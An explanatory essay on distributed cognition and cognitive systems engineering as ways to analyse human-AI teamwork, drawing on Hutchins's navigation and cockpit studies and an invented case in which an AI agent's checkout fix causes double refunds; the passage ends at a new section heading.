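# Joint cognitive systems and distributed cognition as units of analysis for human-AI work

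## The question and the terms it needs

Distributed cognition and cognitive systems engineering are research traditions that study people and their tools as one system to explain how people do complex work. Both took shape in the 1980s. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist, developed distributed cognition largely from studies of navigation on navy ships, and Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed cognitive systems engineering largely from studies of nuclear power plant control rooms. Researchers now apply both to people who work with artificial intelligence (AI).

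An invented but ordinary case shows the kind of question they deal with. One night an online shop's checkout starts rejecting orders. The engineer on call starts an AI agent, a program that can run commands on the shop's computers, and tells it to get the checkout working again as fast as possible. The agent searches the error logs, compares them with the record of recent changes and proposes restoring a configuration file from two days earlier. The engineer reads the agent's three-line summary and approves. Within minutes the orders go through. In the morning the accountants discover that the shop has been paying some refunds twice, because restoring the older file also undid a correction a colleague had made to the refund settings the day before.

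The checkout repair is hard to attribute to either the engineer or the agent alone, because the engineer never located the fault and the agent had no permission to change anything without the engineer's approval. The goal is just as hard to attribute. The engineer wanted a working shop, which includes correct refunds, but the instruction mentioned only the checkout. Several things contributed to the mistake. The agent's comparison of the two files listed the refund setting, but the summary left it out, the engineer approved without opening the comparison, and the colleague had told nobody about the correction.

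### Models, scaffolds, agents and teams

The agent in this case has two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model is a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training. It takes in text or images and produces an output, usually more text, but it cannot open a log file or restart a server by itself. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that supplies instructions and a memory of earlier steps, executes the commands the model writes, and returns the results as new input. An AI agent is a model connected to tools in this way and run in a loop, so that it can take many steps towards the task someone has given it.

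People can easily blame the model for what the scaffold did. Some scaffolds shorten long results before passing them to the model. If the scaffold in the checkout case cut off the file comparison just above the refund setting, the model never received that line, and anyone who tested the model with the full comparison might well find nothing wrong with it.

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents that work on the same task and depend on one another's contributions. "Team" here describes how the work is arranged, and does not imply that the agent shares the people's aims or can do everything a human colleague would do.

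### What a unit of analysis is

A unit of analysis is the thing whose behaviour a study sets out to explain. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, the philosopher Olle Blomberg describes the unit for the study of thinking as whatever system or set of interactions one has to analyse to understand correctly how organisms think and behave. The choice of unit determines which records an investigator collects and which causes can appear in them.

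A psychologist who investigates the double refunds and takes the engineer as the unit will ask about tiredness, time pressure and trust in the agent, and may well recommend training. A software developer who takes the agent as the unit will compare its summary with the files it had processed, and will probably rewrite its instructions. Both may be right about the part they study. But the psychologist has little reason to open the file comparison, and the developer has no record of what the engineer did with the summary. Someone who takes the engineer, the agent, and the files and messages between them as the unit can trace the refund setting from the file comparison, where it appeared, to the summary, which omitted it. No later step gave anyone a reason to go back for it. That investigator might instead propose an approval screen that lists every setting about to change.

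In the encyclopedia article *Cognition, Distributed*, Hutchins uses a rule from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson to decide how large the unit should be. The rule is to draw the boundary so that it does not leave things inexplicable. Hutchins adds that this usually means drawing it where little traffic crosses, but the checkout case is an exception. Messages pass constantly between the engineer and the agent, and hardly at all between them and the colleague who had corrected the refunds. A boundary drawn where traffic is low would exclude the colleague, whose correction is needed to explain the double refunds. When the two criteria conflict, the first must take priority, because the second is only a guide to satisfying it.

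Hutchins's own example of a unit that is too small comes from ship navigation, and it is simple enough to work through. A ship travels 1,500 yards in 3 minutes; how fast is it going in knots, that is, in nautical miles per hour? One can do the algebra on paper. An experienced navigator sees at once that the answer is 15, from a rule that speed in knots equals the number of hundreds of yards covered in 3 minutes. (Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so 100 yards in 3 minutes makes about one nautical mile in an hour.) The rule is no use if the ship has covered 4,000 yards in 7 minutes. For this the navigator turns to a nomogram, a printed sheet with three logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. Speed is distance divided by time, and logarithms turn division into subtraction:

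log(speed) = log(distance) − log(time) + a constant for the units

The sheet's designer spaced the scales so that a straight edge does this subtraction. The navigator lays it across 4,000 yards and 7 minutes and reads the speed, about 17 knots, where the edge crosses the third scale.

Something has computed a quotient here, and the navigator has not divided anything. The navigator's part was to read two scales, line up a ruler and read a third. Hutchins concludes that the processes inside the person are not enough to account for the computation, and that the unit has to include the sheet and the straight edge. He also insists on keeping apart the skills that a person needs to handle a tool and the computation that person and tool achieve together. People who miss this distinction credit the navigator with a feat of mental arithmetic. They also miss a fact about errors, for the nomogram rules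 out the slips that a person can make in algebra. (Someone can still misread a scale, of course.)

Hutchins argues that a navigator using a nomogram calculates with a different set of skills, rather than with an amplified ability to calculate. He follows Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, who criticised the idea of tools as amplifiers in 1980. Someone who writes down a telephone number and reads it later does a memory task by writing and reading, without acquiring a stronger memory. Similarly, the engineer who approves an agent's repair reads a summary and decides whether to rely on it. This is a different job from diagnosing the fault, rather than a faster way of doing it, and someone may be good at one and poor at the other.

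The larger unit also has a practical advantage, because investigators can observe more of how it works. A psychologist who studies one person has to infer what goes on in that person's head. Hutchins points out in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* that an investigator who studies a whole airliner cockpit can look inside it, since much of the information that guides the flight is on dials and cards or in what the pilots say to each other. Human-AI work often leaves a similar record in logs and messages, though investigators still have to infer what happens inside the model.

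Studying the engineer and the agent as one unit does not require believing that they form a mind. Blomberg, drawing on the philosopher Robert Rupert, argues that one can believe all thinking happens inside people's heads and still agree that nobody can understand it without studying how those people use their surroundings. Hutchins goes further and ascribes memory and perception to whole navigation teams, but a reader can use the larger unit of analysis without accepting that claim.

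### How the two traditions began

According to *Cognitive systems*, Bade's (2008) review of their two books on the subject, Hollnagel and Woods began working together in 1979. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that year. They named their field in 1983, in a paper subtitled "New wine in new bottles", which the journal reprinted in 1999. In it, Hollnagel and Woods (1999, *Cognitive systems engineering*) complain that earlier studies of people and machines operated mainly on the physical and physiological level. They propose to study cognitive functions such as planning instead, and they refuse to take the combination of person and machine apart like a mechanism. Flach (2017, *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*) quotes them as saying that machines are "potentially if not actually" cognitive systems, while a man-machine system taken as a whole "is definitely a cognitive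 system".

It was already widely accepted that operators have a mental model of their machine. In their 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods added that the machine also has an image of its operator, meaning the assumptions about users that designers build into it. They made it the designer's task to match this image to the real user. The idea still applies to a scaffold that asks an engineer for approval based on a three-line summary, because it is designed as if the engineer needs to know no more than that.

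Hollnagel and Woods argued mainly against the information-processing view, which treats a mind as something like a computer that receives input, works on it in stages and issues a response. In an account written for Linköping University, Hollnagel objects that this view stressed the physical separateness of people and machines and turned researchers' attention to cognition in the mind. He replies that cognition at work typically involves several people and artefacts spread over space or time. He and Woods instead proposed the joint cognitive system as the unit of analysis, which treats people and machines as one system because together they keep a process under control.

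Distributed cognition got its name in the mid-1980s. Hutchins, its main author, worked at the University of California, San Diego, and set out the approach at length in his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*. The idea was older than the name. In the 1920s the sociologist Maurice Halbwachs had argued that it makes no sense even to discuss memory as the property of an isolated individual, and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky had argued that children first carry out each higher mental function with other people and only later alone. Hutchins also closely studied the physical media that carry information, such as charts and logbooks, and the steps by which people move that information from one medium to the next.

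The two traditions agree on the larger unit but not on a theory of what happens inside it. Hollnagel and Woods wanted to get away from the information-processing view, whereas Hutchins kept its central idea, that thinking consists in creating and transforming representations, and wrote that the classical approach could be applied "with little modification" to a unit larger than one person. Investigators from the two traditions would therefore look for different things. In the checkout case, a follower of Hutchins would trace the refund setting from file to comparison to summary, while a follower of Hollnagel and Woods would start by asking whether the engineer and agent had the shop under control at all, given that neither was watching the refunds.

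### Norman's cognitive engineering and Rasmussen's work analysis

The terms in this area are confusingly similar. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist also at San Diego in those years, introduced "cognitive engineering", and in a 1986 chapter with that title he called it a type of applied cognitive science. He wanted to use scientific knowledge of human action to design machines that people can operate, and the second of his two goals was to make systems that are "pleasant, even fun". His approach starts with a person who has to understand and use a machine, and it applies knowledge about individual minds to the machine's design. Hollnagel and Woods instead study the person and the device together and ask how well the two perform jointly.

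Flach reports that Hollnagel later attributed the confusion to the two meanings of "cognitive systems engineering". It can mean systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems, and Hollnagel and Woods meant the second. Flach counts Norman among the founders of a framework with the cognitive system as its basic unit. This seems generous, because Norman described his project as applying an existing science of the mind.

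Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, started instead from the observation that automation was moving people from controlling a plant directly to supervising it. He saw that every automatic system would eventually meet a situation its designers had not foreseen, and that the supervisors would then have to diagnose the problem and improvise a response. To help them, a designer needs a good description of the process under control. Cognitive work analysis, the method that grew out of his work, maps the constraints on the work: what the plant is for, which functions serve that purpose, and which equipment serves those functions. In the online shop, such an analysis would record that the checkout and refund settings share one file, and that the money paid out in refunds must equal the money owed. These facts hold regardless of who carries out the repair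 and whether an AI agent takes part.

Rasmussen also wrote in 1986 that designers of computer support have to predict which strategy the operator will use to reach a decision. If they predict wrongly, he warned, the operator may be worse off than with the traditional system.

Rasmussen's approach begins with the structure of the controlled process, and Hollnagel and Woods's begins with the people and machines that control it. This difference should not be overstated. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, warns against letting it hide a shared history. Hollnagel and Rasmussen co-wrote a 1981 Risø report on how to analyse operators' performance in nuclear plants, and its method shaped Woods's research for decades. Woods also treats the outside world as one of three elements of cognitive work, along with agents and artefacts, and argues that the three cannot be understood separately.

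### Was any of this new?

Wilson, Helton and Wiggins (2013), in *Cognitive Engineering*, suspect that cognitive engineering is a branch of human factors, the older discipline that fits equipment to the people who use it. They trace it to the observatories of the nineteenth century, where astronomers who timed the same star crossing a marker in the telescope recorded different times. The errors were large enough to upset calculations for navigation, and Ormsby Mitchel in Cincinnati and George Airy at Greenwich set out to measure each observer's personal deviation.

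This is a good precedent for studying people at their instruments, but a weaker one for studying the larger unit. Mitchel and Airy wanted a better observatory, but they measured the observer, whom Mitchel called "an imperfect and variable machine", and so treated the person as a component with a known error. Wilson and colleagues make a stronger case when they worry that researchers who insist on studying intact work systems may neglect controlled experiments, and when they note that advocates have trouble quantifying their gains.

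Wilson and colleagues cite a project, which they credit to cognitive systems engineering, that raised the rate at which US Army soldiers detected landmines from 5% to 95%. The investigators observed expert soldiers, modelled the knowledge and skills they used, and designed new training from the models. As Wilson and colleagues describe it, the result came from analysing how skilled individuals process information, so it gives no particular support to a larger unit of analysis. Flach (2018), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, makes the more modest claim that the field was an evolutionary change. He considers the information-processing approach insufficient rather than wrong, because it doesn't adequately address how people relate events to their purposes and improvise when automation fails.

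The field's present advocates also emphasise improvisation when they discuss AI agents. Ohio State University, where Woods spent much of his career, has organised a year-long research theme on the subject. Its announcement, *Joint Human-AI Systems*, asserts that well-designed joint systems outperform either people or AI in isolation, and that people remain "the only true source of resilience". It offers no measurements for either claim. Experiments could test the first, but only if "well-designed" is defined independently of success, since otherwise the claim would be true by definition.

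## Distributed cognition on a ship's bridge and in a cockpit

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins recalls boarding a US Navy ship in November 1980 to learn what the operators of its steam plant knew, not to study navigation. After most of a week in the steam plant, he spent a day on the bridge while the ship came in from the Pacific to Seattle, and the book grew out of that day.

Hutchins asks of a crew and its instruments together what cognitive scientists ask of one mind: how the system represents information, what transforms a representation, and how it gets from one place to the next. The answers trace a series of representational states, each of which is information held in a particular medium, such as a pencil line or a spoken number. Information moves from one state to the next when someone coordinates two media, for instance by reading a scale aloud. For each medium, the investigator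 notes how long it holds the information and who can see or hear it, and only then asks what must be going on in people's heads. Hutchins follows this order in his cockpit study because describing what happens outside the pilots' heads narrows down what could be happening inside them.

### A position fix, medium by medium

Close to land, a crew can find its ship's position from the directions of landmarks. Hutchins studied how Navy crews did this in the 1980s, with paper charts and hand tools. One person could usually navigate at sea, but a team took over when the ship entered or left port, and it repeated the whole procedure about every three minutes.

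The information starts as the direction of the lighthouse from the ship. An observer on the ship's side turns the alidade, a telescopic sight, until its hairline lines up with the lighthouse. The gyrocompass, an electrically powered compass that finds true north, controls a scale of degrees beneath the hairline, so the direction is now a point on a scale. The observer reads it as three digits, 0-4-7, and speaks them into a telephone circuit, where they last only as long as the sound. On the bridge, a recorder writes 047 in the bearing log and says it aloud.

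The plotter hears the number and sets the hoey, a protractor with one long arm, to 47 degrees, which turns the number into an angle between two parts of a tool. He lays the hoey on the chart so that its arm passes through the printed symbol for the lighthouse and its base lines up with the chart's directions, then draws a pencil line along the arm. The ship must be somewhere on that line, because the lighthouse has a bearing of 047 only from points on it.

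A line to a second landmark crosses the first line and gives the ship's position. Navigators normally plot a third line, and because no measurement is perfect, the three form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point. A large triangle means there was an error somewhere in the process.

Nobody on the bridge carries out the whole computation. The observer doesn't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter never needs to look at the lighthouse. *One Knot (could have been) Equal about 1.5 Degrees*, a thread on a mariners' forum, follows the book in describing the observer's task as analog-to-digital conversion and the plotter's as the reverse. Digits are easy to pass on by telephone, but they are also easy to get wrong without noticing, because 147 sounds as reasonable as 047 to someone who is only reading a scale.

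Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, report surprisingly high rates of error in the teams they observed aboard several ships. The teams caught and corrected virtually all of these errors, so few showed in their final output. They could do this partly because of the triangle, and partly because the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction and so notices when one makes no sense. It also helped that navigators learned the simple job of taking bearings first and moved on to recording and plotting later, in the same order in which the information travels. Whoever met an error had therefore usually done the job in which it arose. Seifert and Hutchins found no sign that anyone had planned this.

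The triangle measures disagreement between the three lines, which is slightly different from error. If all three bearings are wrong by the same amount, the triangle normally grows. But if the ship is on the circle that passes through the three landmarks, the three wrong lines still meet at a single point, some way round the circle from the true position. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, another thread on the forum, a contributor who knew Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 confirms Hutchins's account and adds that a separate team plotted the position by radar at the same time, which provided a further check.

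### When the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins was filming on one bridge when the ship lost its main gyrocompass while entering a narrow channel. The observers could no longer read true bearings. They could still measure a relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark, and the ship still had a magnetic compass. From these the team had to calculate each true bearing (TB), using a formula that Hutchins (2007) gives in *Enaction, imagination, and insight*:

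TB = C + D + V + RB

C is the heading on the magnetic compass and RB is the relative bearing. V is variation, the correction for the angle between magnetic and true north in that area. D is deviation, the correction for the ship's own magnetic effect on the compass. Deviation changes with the ship's heading, and the crew kept a card of its values near the helm. In an invented example, a compass heading of 225°, a deviation of 3°, a variation of 14° and a relative bearing of 58° add up to a true bearing of 300°.

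The crew plotted 38 lines of position without the deviation, trying one method after another for computing C + V + RB. A 3° error moves the line for a landmark 4,000 yards away by about 210 yards (4,000 × tan 3°). The plotter complained of "monstrous" triangles and checked his lines without finding the fault. He then nudged the hoey on the chart to see which lines would give a better fix. Two of them improved when he turned them slightly clockwise. While setting the hoey for the third, he drew a sharp breath, stopped, went to the deviation card and came back saying "add three to everything". With that correction, the new lines made a small triangle.

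The crew also had to find a way to divide up the arithmetic. The order of the additions affects the amount of work but not the answer. Calculating three bearings separately takes nine additions, three for each. But C, D and V are the same for every landmark sighted at that moment, and their sum is the ship's true heading. A team that works out the heading first needs two additions for it and one more for each landmark, or five in total. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a rather chaotic search through ways of calculating and dividing the work before the team settled into a stable arrangement of this kind.

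Nobody had designed this division of labour. Hutchins accepts that conscious thought produced parts of the solution (the missing deviation is surely one), but he argues that the division of labour arose as individuals each adapted to the demands immediately in front of them. This is a striking claim to base on one episode. Even if a video shows that nobody proposed the arrangement aloud, somebody could still have thought of it.

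Hutchins acknowledged another limit in 2007, writing that his 1995 analysis, which followed the calculations, had failed to explain how the plotter discovered the missing term. He speculated that the plotter's hands were still primed for a small clockwise turn when he looked at the scale, and that this readiness combined with what he saw to give him the idea of adding a small number. If Hutchins is right, explaining the behaviour of the larger unit sometimes requires looking more closely at one person within it.

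### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In the late 1980s Hutchins moved his fieldwork to airliners. An airliner's wings suit fast flight, so to fly slowly without stalling (abruptly losing lift), the crew has to extend slats at the front edge of the wing and flaps at the rear. They do this in stages as the aircraft slows, because the airflow at high speed puts a heavy load on the flaps. Each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, and the crew needs to know the right speed at the right moment, when it is busiest.

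In the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, they prepare about 25 to 30 minutes before landing. The pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a panel, say 121,600 lb, and opens a booklet of printed cards at the one for 122,000 lb. These are the four speeds from the card that the crew will mark:

| Wing setting | Speed at 122,000 lb |
|---|---|
| Slats and flaps in | 227 knots (minimum) |
| Slats out, flaps in | 177 knots (minimum) |
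| Slats out, flaps at 15° | 152 knots (minimum) |
| Slats out, flaps at 40° | 128 knots (landing speed) |

The pilot not flying posts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds, and the pilot flying reads them back. Each pilot slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to these speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial. Later, as the aircraft slows and the needle approaches the marker at 227, the pilot flying calls for the slats. The other pilot can check that the speed is right for the change, then moves a handle to the label that matches the call.

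Before landing, both pilots compare the markers on their own dial with those on the other dial and the card, and confirm aloud that they match. This check will catch a misplaced marker but not the wrong card, because both dials would then agree with the card and with each other. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the panel. Hutchins points out that the panel is only a few inches above where crews normally post the card.

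A crew may not act on a correct reading even when it is in plain view. In *The Cockpit as Multiple Activity System*, Hazlehurst (2003) quotes a 1984 synopsis of a simulator experiment in which a crew meant to dump fuel until the aircraft weighed 570,000 lb. The flight engineer calculated a dump time about a third as long as needed, then stopped dumping even sooner. Near the end of the flight, with the display showing 647,000 lb, he rechecked his calculations for a minute and a half and announced that the weight computer must be wrong. The crew landed 77,000 lb too heavy.

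Hutchins calls the whole arrangement the cockpit's memory because the crew creates a representation, keeps it, and later uses it to organise what they do. Either pilot could forget the number 152 as soon as the markers were in place, and the flaps would still go out at the right speed. The pilots must remember what each marker means, since nothing on the dial names the wing setting that belongs to it. But a complete theory of their individual memories would leave out the booklet, the card and the markers, where the cockpit holds most of what it needs. (Some philosophers object to calling such a system cognitive, but this argument about where the speeds are does not depend on the word.)

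Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to describe speed markers as memory aids, as people usually do, because they change the pilot's task without strengthening the pilot's memory. Without a marker, a pilot has to remember a speed, read the needle against the scale and compare the two numbers. With a marker, the pilot only has to see whether the needle is near it. The nomogram for ship speeds likewise changes its user's task.

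Pilots also use the dial in ways its designers did not plan. On the final approach, an orange marker indicates the target speed, and the pilot not flying must call out any deviation of more than five knots. The base of this marker is about ten knots wide. If the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target, and the pilot can skip the subtraction. An engineer told Hutchins that the specification for the equivalent marker on the Boeing 757 and 767 does not state the width of the base. The engineers had drawn it to be easy to find and never hide more than one large tick mark.

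The cockpit study is partly a composite. Hutchins had observed crews on more than 100 airline flights, analysed simulator recordings and trained as a pilot, and he says he never saw a crew fail to set the approach speeds. But he presents a "somewhat stylized" landing, with procedures from an airline's manual, because he feared that real episodes would contain too much technical detail for readers who don't fly. He does not count errors or compare crews with and without markers. His claim that a marker is much less likely to lose a speed than a pilot is to forget it is very plausible, but he did not measure it. He also did not measure what the pilots remembered, and he says that nobody can know without further evidence how long the pilots themselves remember the speeds.

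### From description to prediction

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, turned these studies into a programme for designing computer tools. Their first principle is that a cognitive process includes all the elements that work together in it, wherever they are. Their second is that handling objects or talking to a colleague can be as much a part of the process as anything in the brain. They distinguish three ways a process can be distributed. It can be spread across people, as when one pilot watches the speed so that the other can watch the runway. It can be shared between a person and an object, as when a pilot judges the needle against a marker. It can also be spread over time, as when the crew finds the speeds in a quiet period and uses them in a busy one.

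They also list regularities they expect to find widely. People set up structure in their surroundings, have to work to stay coordinated, and "offload cognitive effort to the environment whenever practical", and groups can balance the load between members.

A critic can fairly ask what this work predicts. The claim about offloading rules out very little, because whenever people keep a task in their heads, one can say that offloading it was not practical. Even an exact description of the MD-80 cockpit does not show how a different cockpit will perform. Wilson and colleagues raised the same worry about studying intact work systems while neglecting controlled experiments.

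Hollan and colleagues concede that observation alone often leaves several explanations open, and they propose experiments to decide between them. They still want to begin with observation, because it can reveal some facts about work that an experimenter would not think to test for. For example, they saw that pilots routinely leave a test pattern on the weather radar to remind themselves that a fuel transfer is in progress.

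The best support for their reply is the history of the airspeed dial. Makers of newer cockpits replaced it with a tape, a digital strip display. Hutchins had found that pilots rarely think of speed as a number, relying instead on where the needle lies among the marked speeds. This implies that a display without that layout can make the pilot's work harder even if its speed reading is perfectly accurate. Hollan and colleagues report that the tapes then in use at Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker had removed the layout by accident, and that the designers of the Boeing 737-700 returned to a digital copy of the old dial. Hollan's team designed a tape that restored the layout, and proposed using eye-tracking to test whether pilots could use it without looking straight at it.

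Hazlehurst built a computational model of how a three-person Boeing 727 crew works. He analysed about two minutes of video of the crew running through the pre-take-off checklist in a simulator. The flight engineer read out each item and waited for the answer. At "compass indicators" the captain interrupted because he was unsure of the taxiway. About 15 seconds later the engineer read out the item again, and the check continued. The engineer was therefore keeping the crew's place in the list as well as reading it. Later airliners have no flight engineer, and Hazlehurst's analysis implies that their designers should have asked what would keep the crew's place instead.

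These are conditional, local predictions that removing a particular object or role will harm a particular part of the work unless something else does the same job. They don't specify how much harm to expect, and researchers have tested few of them. Hutchins did compare a redesigned autopilot display with that of the Boeing 747-400 in a NASA simulator, but his summary of the project, *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*, gives no result. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, Josten (2026) reviewed 51 publications relevant to operating ships from a distance. He finds that researchers have moved towards whole-system explanations, as Hutchins would have wished, but he still calls for studies that test these explanations by intervening in real operations.

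### A language model as a medium

A language model can be one of the media on such a trail. In *Channels and Substrates*, Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026) apply Hutchins's approach to people who analyse data with several devices at once. They call any medium that can carry information a "substrate", such as air, paper, a screen or a variable in a running program, and they draw on earlier work in which a computational substrate also transforms what it holds. On this view, typing a request to a model and jotting a note on paper are the same kind of event, because both move information from one medium to another and change its form.

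Much of Hutchins's method therefore carries over. Someone investigating the online shop's double refunds can ask how long each medium lasted, from the configuration files to the model's summary, and who could see it.

Writing with a model also changes the writer's task. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, reviewed 28 papers on collaborative writing and concluded that people who write with a model move from planning, writing and reviewing to planning, delegating and reviewing. A pilot loses nothing important by no longer comparing two numbers, but writers work out much of what they think while composing. Yukita and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who wrote essays with ChatGPT struggled to quote from them, and a few weeks later many could not recall their topic. Yukita and colleagues recommend that a model write in short passages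 for the writer to inspect and revise, but they have not yet tested the interfaces they sketch for this.

The comparison with an instrument fails because instruments transform information by a fixed rule that somebody worked out beforehand and that anyone can test. The nomogram turns a distance and a time into a speed, and the booklet of cards turns a weight into a set of speeds. The same weight gives the same speeds on every flight, so if a marker is wrong, the crew knows that somebody chose the wrong card, misread it or slid the marker to the wrong place.

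A language model has no comparable rule for what a summary must contain. Its output depends on its instructions, the rest of the text it receives and, usually, chance. Given the same file comparison, it might mention the refund setting in one summary and omit it from the next. It may also add something that was in none of the files. Elmqvist and colleagues, describing earlier research on data analysts, write that information passes from notes to speech to a typed query to a display, with each transformation "preserving meaning". A plotter can safely assume this of a hoey, but someone using a language model has to check whether it is true each time.

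An omission from a model's summary is also harder to detect than a wrongly set marker in a cockpit. A pilot can check a marker against the card at a glance because both show the same few numbers. An engineer can check a summary only by reading the source, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. On the ship, a bad bearing normally produces a large triangle on the chart, which the plotter will notice without looking for it, but a setting missing from a summary leaves no visible sign. The engineer can ask the model whether it left anything out, but that answer also needs checking. A second copy of the model might well omit the same setting, much as three bearings can share an error.

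Ordinary software could supply the missing check, because it can compare two files by a fixed rule. It could count the settings about to change and display the number directly above the model's summary, as close as the MD-80's weight display is to the speed card. If the count were three and the summary described two changes, the engineer would know that something was missing before reading either file.

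## What a joint cognitive system is and where its boundary lies

If the online shop's engineer uses a program that counts changed settings, anyone judging how well the new arrangement works must first decide what it includes. The engineer, the agent and the counting program clearly belong, but it is less clear whether the colleague who corrected the refund settings or the company that trained the agent's model does. Hutchins followed information from one medium to the next, which gives no clear place to stop. Hollnagel and Woods proposed a stopping rule based on control in their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*.

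### Defined by what it does

According to the book, as quoted by Bade, a cognitive system can "modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is a measure of disorder, and an anti-entropic end is a state of order that would decay if nothing maintained it, such as an aircraft staying at the right height or a shop paying each refund once. In his handbook entry *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Gordon Baxter defines a cognitive system more plainly as one that can control what it does.

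Lintern (2007), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, describes two cases of unplanned order that help test the definition. A fluid heated from below can organise itself into regular rolls. It is not a cognitive system, because it has no goal and learns nothing from one heating to the next. Army ants turn the direction of their raids by about 22.5 degrees each day. After 16 raids they have gone once round their nest, and they move to a new site. No ant has this plan, and each responds only to scent trails that ants have laid. The colony probably qualifies as a cognitive system, because its earlier raids affect where it goes next and this keeps it fed.

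Machines can also be cognitive systems on this definition. An AI model that answers one request and stops hardly qualifies, because what happens to its answer cannot change what it does. If a scaffold returns the result of each command to the same model, the model can try a different search when the first one fails. This makes the agent a cognitive system, at least for the length of a task, whether or not it understands the task.

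Hollnagel and Woods defined a joint cognitive system by what it does rather than what it is. They deliberately left its internal workings unspecified, in keeping with their case against the information-processing view. The system doesn't even need to make a product. A tightrope walker, for example, is in control if she keeps her balance. This definition lets an investigator describe an engineer and an agent in the same terms before and after the vendor replaces the model. But two models can behave identically on every task so far and differ on the next one because they work differently inside, and a definition based on behaviour doesn't help predict which will fail.

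A cognitive system becomes joint when it works with another cognitive system or with an artefact. In Baxter's account, a person using a tool is a joint cognitive system, and so are two people working together, but a person alone is only a cognitive system. Bade adds that two machines can form one. Hollnagel also wanted the concept to apply at many levels of aggregation, so an engineer with an agent can be one joint cognitive system within a larger one, the shop's whole technical department.

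Hollnagel and Woods describe the parts of such a system as having "co-agency" rather than as interacting. Studying co-agency means starting with what a person and a machine achieve together, such as a working checkout, and then looking at what each contributes, whereas studying interaction means starting with the person and the machine and looking at what passes between them.

Lintern distinguishes "joint" from "shared". The parts of a joint system coordinate their actions, while a shared resource is one that all of them possess equally. The engineer and the agent acted jointly when they restored the configuration file, but they did not share the file comparison in any useful sense, because the engineer never opened it.

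### Two questions that draw the boundary

Hollnagel and Lind set out the parts of a control problem in a diagram. A process, A, has to reach some goal. A control system, C, receives information about A and acts on A. Everything else that can affect A belongs to the environment, B, a source of disturbances. Drawing the boundary of a joint cognitive system largely means deciding what to put in B.

Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book offers two questions for deciding this. Does the part matter for the system's ability to keep control? And can the system effectively control the part? Together the answers yield four cases:

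| | The system can control it | The system cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **It matters for keeping control** | Inside the system | Outside, in the environment |
| **It does not matter** | Inside or outside, as convenient | Left out of the description |

Suppose an analyst at a food company has until Friday to report which suppliers a new import tariff will affect. She uses an AI agent that runs on a vendor's model and searches the web. Her instructions to the agent and its list of permitted websites are inside the system because they matter and she can change them. The government's tariff pages also matter, but they belong to the environment because she cannot control what they contain or when they change. The vendor's model is also part of the environment if the vendor can update it without asking her. She can choose the colour of the report's cover, but it makes no difference. The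 analysis can leave out the colour of the vendor's office walls, which she doesn't control and which has no effect on the report.

The answers change when someone else does the analysis for another purpose. The company's IT manager may be deciding how staff should use the agent over the next year, and he can choose a different vendor or insist on a contract that fixes the model's version. The vendor may want to know why its model misreads tariff tables for many customers.

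| Part | Analyst: a correct report by Friday | IT manager: good use of the agent next year | Vendor: fewer misread tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst and her instructions | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Which model the agent runs on | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| How the vendor trains the model | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| The government's tariff pages | Outside | Outside | Outside |

For the vendor, the analyst is part of the environment. Her instructions affect how well the model reads a table, but the vendor cannot choose them, so it must build a model that handles whatever she writes. The analyst and the model are the same in each column.

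The agent was easy to put inside the system only because the analyst seemed able to control it. Hollnagel and Woods distinguish two ways of using an artefact that help in examining this assumption. In an embodiment relation, a person acts through the artefact, which adds to the responses they can make. In a hermeneutic relation, the artefact interprets the process for the person and handles all communication with the process. Hollnagel and Woods warn that more sophisticated computers make the hermeneutic relation more likely, and that the operator may end up with shallow knowledge that depends on how the computer presents the process.

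If the analyst uses the agent to find tariff pages and then reads them herself, she is close to an embodiment relation. If she reads only the table that the agent compiles, the relation is hermeneutic, and her evidence that the agent is under control comes from the agent itself. She can still answer the second boundary question, but only by opening some of the pages. If the pages repeatedly contradict the table and new instructions make no difference, the agent is, like the tariff pages, one of the things she has to cope with.

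Some advocates draw the boundary much wider. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, puts the designer inside the joint system along with the operator and the technology. This suits the federation's purpose of getting controllers and designers to develop new equipment together. It would be a poor choice for studying how a controller handles the next ten minutes of traffic, because the controller cannot influence the designer in that time, so the designer has to count as part of the background.

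Hospitals also have to choose where to draw the system's boundary. *From Joint Cognitive Systems to Human–AI Joint Cognitive Systems* (2026), an article in *Nursing Science Quarterly*, evaluates the framework using Meleis's model, a nursing method for judging theories, and applies it to assessing the risks of anaesthesia in childbirth. An anaesthetist making such an assessment can usually overrule an AI system's risk score but cannot retrain the model that produced it. For the care of one patient, the joint system therefore includes what the anaesthetist does with the score but not the model's training. A critique of a theory can show whether its concepts are clear enough to make such distinctions, but a trial would be needed to show whether making them helps clinicians assess risk better.

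### A different question: the extended mind

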